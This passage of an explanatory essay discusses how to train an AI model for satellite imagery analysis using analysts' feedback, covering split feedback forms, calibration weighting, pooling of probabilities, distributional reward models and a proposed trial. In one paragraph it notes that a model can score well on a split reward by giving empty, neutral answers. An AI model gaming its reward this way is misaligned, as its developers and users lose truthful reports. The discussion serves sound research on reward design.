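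Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer much easier than redoing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On hard mazes, an explanation that made a wrong route easy to spot reduced over-reliance. A model that reports a launcher parked in the open could outline the launch rails and give a measured length, and an analyst could check both in seconds. If six vehicles are under netting, the rails are hidden, so the analyst would still need another image or source.

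## Ways to use analyst feedback and to test the result

An analyst who can't check a draft against the image has to rely on the model's training. Developers can ask analysts for more than a choice between two drafts, and they can use analysts' preferences for some parts of a report and known outcomes for others. Researchers have tested parts of these designs on chatbot answers, crowdworkers' labels and British intelligence analysts solving a written problem, but apparently not on imagery analysts.

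### Asking about clarity, evidence and belief separately

An analyst who chooses Report A may find it easy to read, think the image supports it, or believe it for some other reason. A split form asks about each of these. For "Six missile launchers have deployed", the form might look like this:

| Question | Analyst's entry | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report clear and relevant? | Clear 5/5, relevant 4/5 | Reward for wording |
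| What in the image supports each claim? | "Six": six outlines marked. "Launchers" and "deployed": nothing marked | Penalty for unsupported claims |
| How likely is each explanation? | Launchers 60%, transporters 30%, decoys 10% | Scored once somebody finds out |

A split feedback form is meant to record whether an analyst likes an answer separately from whether the analyst believes it. The developer can then reward short, clear sentences without also teaching the model that the vehicles are launchers. A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs is meant to correct the reward after the two judgements have already been mixed.

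*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends this kind of division because raters do different jobs. When they judge style, they apply the developer's own preferences to new cases, so the developer may overrule them. Their judgements of fact serve as evidence, so the developer should choose raters with relevant expertise. An agency could therefore ask commanders to rate clarity and relevance, and have its experienced analysts rate only the evidence and the probabilities. Coyne's argument is philosophical and does not settle how much weight each part should get.

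Training on separate scores adds little training time. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used three reward models for long written answers, trained them on 2,800 examples and added up their weighted scores, which lengthened training by about 1%. But a model can do well on some parts of a split reward by saying very little. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which splits a reward to reduce sycophancy, notes that empty, neutral answers could satisfy two of its parts, and adds a reward for correctness where the truth is known. If the reward from analyst feedback is split, the score for the probabilities would have to reward correctness.

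Raters also struggle to answer the questions independently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark specific errors in language models' answers, then compared the marks with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also rated answers as less factual when those answers belonged to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. An analyst who likes Report A might likewise find more evidence for it in the image. It is safest to take the probabilities from a second analyst who has seen the image but neither draft, though this takes up another person's time.

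Breaking a text into single claims may help people judge it. In *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 160 people compared chatbot answers, sometimes as ordinary text and sometimes with the claims listed and matched up. With the claims listed, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each judgement took 18 seconds longer. "Accuracy" here meant agreeing with earlier raters' votes, so the experiment doesn't show that people became better at recognising the truth. Shi and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for judging tone or coherence, which is another reason to rate clarity on the whole report.

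Collecting feedback mainly requires analysts' time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people rated pairs of 500-word stories on six qualities, and each rater's median time per pair was between 108 and 418 seconds. At that pace, one pass through 2,800 pairs would take between 84 and 325 hours. Imagery reports are shorter than stories, but marking evidence on an image is slower than reading. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had raters judge seven qualities of coding answers and told them not to judge correctness. A developer could likewise include factual questions on only a sample of the forms.

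### Giving more weight to accurate analysts

A developer can also find out which analysts tend to be right. The agency mixes cases with known answers, such as clearings from staged exercises, into analysts' ordinary rating work without telling them which cases these are. The developer then gives more weight to the other ratings of analysts who do well on these cases.

The best-known procedure of this kind is the classical model, or Cooke's method. As *Expert Elicitation*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, explains, experts answer both the real questions and calibration questions from their own field that have known answers. They usually give ranges rather than single figures. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The calibration score, $C$, measures how well the ranges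 match the known answers, and the information score, $I$, rewards narrow ranges. In the usual version,

$$w_e \propto C_e \times I_e$$

for each expert $e$ whose calibration score is above a cut-off, and everyone else gets a weight of zero.

Suppose an analyst gives 90% ranges for the lengths of 20 vehicles whose true lengths are known. If the analyst is well calibrated, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true length. At the hit rate of the Canadian analysts who estimated city populations, about 11 would. An analyst who always answers "between 2 and 40 metres" would never miss, but would earn a low information score.

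For preference training, the developer could multiply each choice by the analyst's weight. If 70 analysts chose Report A and 30 chose Report B, but each of the 30 had three times the weight, B would win by 90 to 70. The weights should apply only to factual judgements, because someone who identifies launchers well doesn't necessarily know what a commander finds clear.

Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding". If one case in ten has a known answer, analysts spend a tenth of their rating time being tested, and staging those cases takes further resources. Twenty cases would also be too few to separate skill from luck, so the weights need checking on further cases that were not used to set them.

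Weighting analysts by their track record cannot remove an error they all share, and a poor choice of test cases could make it worse. In 2002, the analysts with the best record on Iraq's real chemical shipments of the 1980s might have been the most convinced that a tanker was a sign of chemical weapons. Test cases should therefore include decoys and harmless lookalikes as well as real targets.

### Correcting and pooling analysts' estimates

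Some ways of improving analysts' judgements don't require knowing the correct answers. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that 50 British analysts gave for a captured man belonging to each of four fictional tribes. He had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The total averaged 154% among analysts who did not use the analysis of competing hypotheses and 177% among those who did.

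The researchers first made each analyst's figures coherent by moving them to the nearest set that added up to 100%. If an analyst gave launchers 70%, transporters 40% and decoys 20%, the total would be 130%, and subtracting 10 points from each would leave 60%, 30% and 10%. The researchers then averaged the corrected figures, weighting every analyst equally.

| Estimates | Average error, in percentage points | Reduction |
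|---|---|---|
| As the analysts gave them | 23 | |
| Made coherent | 15 | 35% |
| Made coherent and averaged over all 50 | 9 | 61% |

Groups of three gave most of the benefit of averaging. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

These gains are large for such simple arithmetic, but they are weaker evidence of the analysts' insight than they seem. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated figures by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme guesses towards the middle. However, averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the estimates came from real analysts, so those estimates did contain some shared knowledge.

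For an imagery model, a developer could ask three analysts for probabilities on each image, correct and average them, and use the average as the training target for images with no available outcome. This triples the analyst time per image, and averaging reduces errors that differ between analysts but not errors they share.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Averaging also hides how far analysts disagreed, and developers often discard that information deliberately. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of preference data, used three to five raters per sample and excluded samples on which even the three closest ratings differed widely. An imagery developer who did the same would throw out many of the clearings that are hardest to judge.

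Distributional preference learning preserves disagreement among raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) start from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is not available to the reward model. For example, one analyst may know which unit has its barracks near the clearing, and another may not. The paper proves that ordinary preference training ranks answers by how often each beats the others on average, regardless of how strong the reasons behind each choice are.

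Their method gives each answer a range of rewards instead of a single number. In one version the range has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability. A 70% vote for Report A fits a gap of 0.74 between the means if both spreads are 1, but also a gap of 0.15 if both are 0.2. The model can tell these apart only by seeing how the same kinds of report fare in many other comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels for single answers, such as good, normal or bad, which an analyst could supply in seconds.

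Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the two combined. The drop showed that something was missing from the data. They also scored each answer by the low end of its range of possible rewards, so that an answer some raters would strongly reject scored badly. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, the reward model then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

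In the clearing, the same caution would probably favour Report B, since fewer analysts would object to it strongly. But a wide range of rewards doesn't show whether the analysts disagree about the vehicles, about how soon to warn or about house style. The range could even come from analysts who change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If each person had a stable preference and sometimes clicked against it, about one click in five was wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another, and suggests that such a rater may have no stable preference. An agency could repeat a few comparisons to see how much of its analysts' disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

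Later methods represent the disagreement with several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of models that split in the same proportions as the raters, so about seven in ten would score Report A higher. The number of models needed depends on how closely the split has to match, not on the number of raters. Some methods need each choice labelled with the rater's identity, but *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) works from anonymous choices. That would suit analysts who don't want a permanent record of their mistakes, though the agency could not then give more weight to the more accurate analysts.

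The developer still has to decide what the trained model should write. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), picking one of the reward models at random each time preserves the variety of views, which is useful for creative work. This makes no sense for the vehicles in the clearing, because seven commanders in ten would read that they were launchers and the other three that they were transporters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a system can collect diverse views and still lose them by giving only one answer. An imagery report can avoid both problems by stating the main judgement and the alternative together, as long as the probabilities attached to them don't come straight from the vote.

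### Seven analysts against three

Suppose ten analysts each say what is under the netting, and seven say launchers and three say transporters. Training the model to write "70% likely to be launchers" would confuse the share of analysts who said launchers with the probability that the vehicles are launchers. That probability also depends on how often analysts are wrong, in which direction, and whether they make the same mistakes.

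The calculation multiplies the odds before the vote by the strength of each vote. If every analyst is right 70% of the time, whichever vehicle is there, a vote for launchers multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and a vote for transporters divides them by the same amount. Three votes on each side cancel out, which leaves four:

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30$$

Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of about 97%. The same vote gives very different answers under other assumptions:

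| Assumptions | Probability of launchers |
|---|---|
| Analysts are right 70% of the time and err independently; both vehicles are equally common | 97% |
| The same, but transporters are four times as common | 88% |
| Both are equally common, but analysts say "launchers" for 80% of launchers and 60% of transporters | 48% |
| Both are equally common and analysts are right 70% of the time, but the seven all relied on one report and count as one vote | 16% |

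The votes also don't show how sure each analyst was. If the seven analysts who voted for launchers each thought them 60% likely, and the other three 40% likely, the average estimate would be 54%, even though 70% of the votes were for launchers.

On ordinary labelling tasks, the majority tends to be right more often than its share of the vote implies, as one would expect if people mostly make separate mistakes. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of 39 sets of human labels for images, text and other material. Methods that estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of votes were overconfident. Averaging these estimates with the vote shares, then adjusting the result on cases with known answers, reduced the error. Those datasets don't appear to include deliberate attempts to deceive the labellers, such as hiding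 launchers, so an agency can't assume that its own vote shares also understate the majority's accuracy.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how to correct for a known bias. Over many similar clearings, let $v$ be the share of votes for launchers, $b$ how often analysts say "launchers" when launchers are there, and $a$ how often they say it when they aren't. The share of clearings that really hold launchers is then

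$$\frac{v-a}{b-a} = \frac{0.70-0.60}{0.80-0.60} = 50\%$$

with the figures from the third row of the table. In their experiments, adjusting a model to match uncorrected votes could make it less well calibrated to the truth. They can estimate $a$ and $b$ without known answers by looking at how several raters' votes coincide, but only if the raters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Analysts who share an expectation about netting break that assumption, so an agency would again need some verified cases.

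A vote share is a sensible training target for questions of priority, such as how soon to warn the commander. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) deals with labels like these, where people disagree and no single answer is correct.

### A trial to compare the positions

A randomised trial could settle which kind of training helps analysts most, which none of these designs does. An agency would stage clearings with known contents and photograph them as a satellite would. It would train three models from the same starting point, one on analysts' preferences, one on the ICD 203 standards and one on verified outcomes. It would then randomly assign serving analysts to work with one of the three models or with none. Training on outcomes looks feasible, because *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained a satellite-image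 model using only rewards that software could check, such as whether an answer was right or a box overlapped the correct one.

Each analyst might report on 60 images, 12 of them with drafts that the researchers know are wrong. The researchers shouldn't write the wrong drafts, because an invented draft could sound more confident than one the model wrote. Instead, they could have each model write many drafts for every image, and show a wrong one for the same 12 images in each group. Half of the errors should be ones analysts commonly make and half ones they rarely make, to test whether analysts miss more errors when the draft agrees with their own first guess.

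The researchers would measure how accurate analysts are when the draft is right and when it is wrong, how well calibrated their final probabilities are, and how long each report takes. They would also count how often analysts abandon a correct answer after reading a draft. That count requires analysts to answer before they see the draft, but answering first changes how people use advice. The researchers should therefore ask for a first answer on a random half of the images and have analysts work as normal on the other half.

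| Position | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Match analysts' preferences | Analysts with this model work faster and are at least as accurate as the other groups, including on wrong drafts |
| Meet written standards | Analysts with this model catch the most wrong drafts and lose little accuracy on right ones |
| Match verified outcomes | Analysts with this model give the best-calibrated probabilities and rely on drafts less when they are wrong |
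| Leave judgement to analysts | The group with no model is the most accurate, or the models spoil more correct answers than they repair wrong ones |

Supporters of the last position would still let machines describe what is visible, so the group with no model tests that position only indirectly. A fifth group, whose model only describes the image, would test it directly.

The results could easily point in different directions. If $e$ is how often a model errs in ordinary use, analysts' overall accuracy is

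$$(1-e)\,a_{\text{right}} + e\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are their accuracy when the draft is right and when it is wrong. Suppose these are 92% and 30% with the preference model, and 88% and 60% with the outcome model. If both models err equally often, the preference model gives better results as long as they err on fewer than about 12% of images, and the outcome model does beyond that. If analysts with no model are right 80% of the time, the preference model becomes worse than nothing once it errs on more than about 19%. The agency would have to measure each model's own error rate on a larger set of images, without analysts, before it could choose.

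*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) is a precedent for the basic design. It compared crowdworkers who labelled quotations unaided to others who saw AI suggestions in one of three forms, and recorded how long they took. Recruiting enough analysts would be harder. In the experiment by Mandel and colleagues, the group without the structured technique was more accurate by about 0.45 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference, but each group had only 25 analysts, so the difference could have been due to chance. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 80 people per group, or 320 for four groups. At four minutes an image, the trial would take about 1,280 hours of analysts' time.

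An agency that can't spare so many people could have each analyst use every model in random order, as Shi and colleagues did with their two ways of showing text. This would require far fewer analysts, but habits they formed with one model could carry over to the next.
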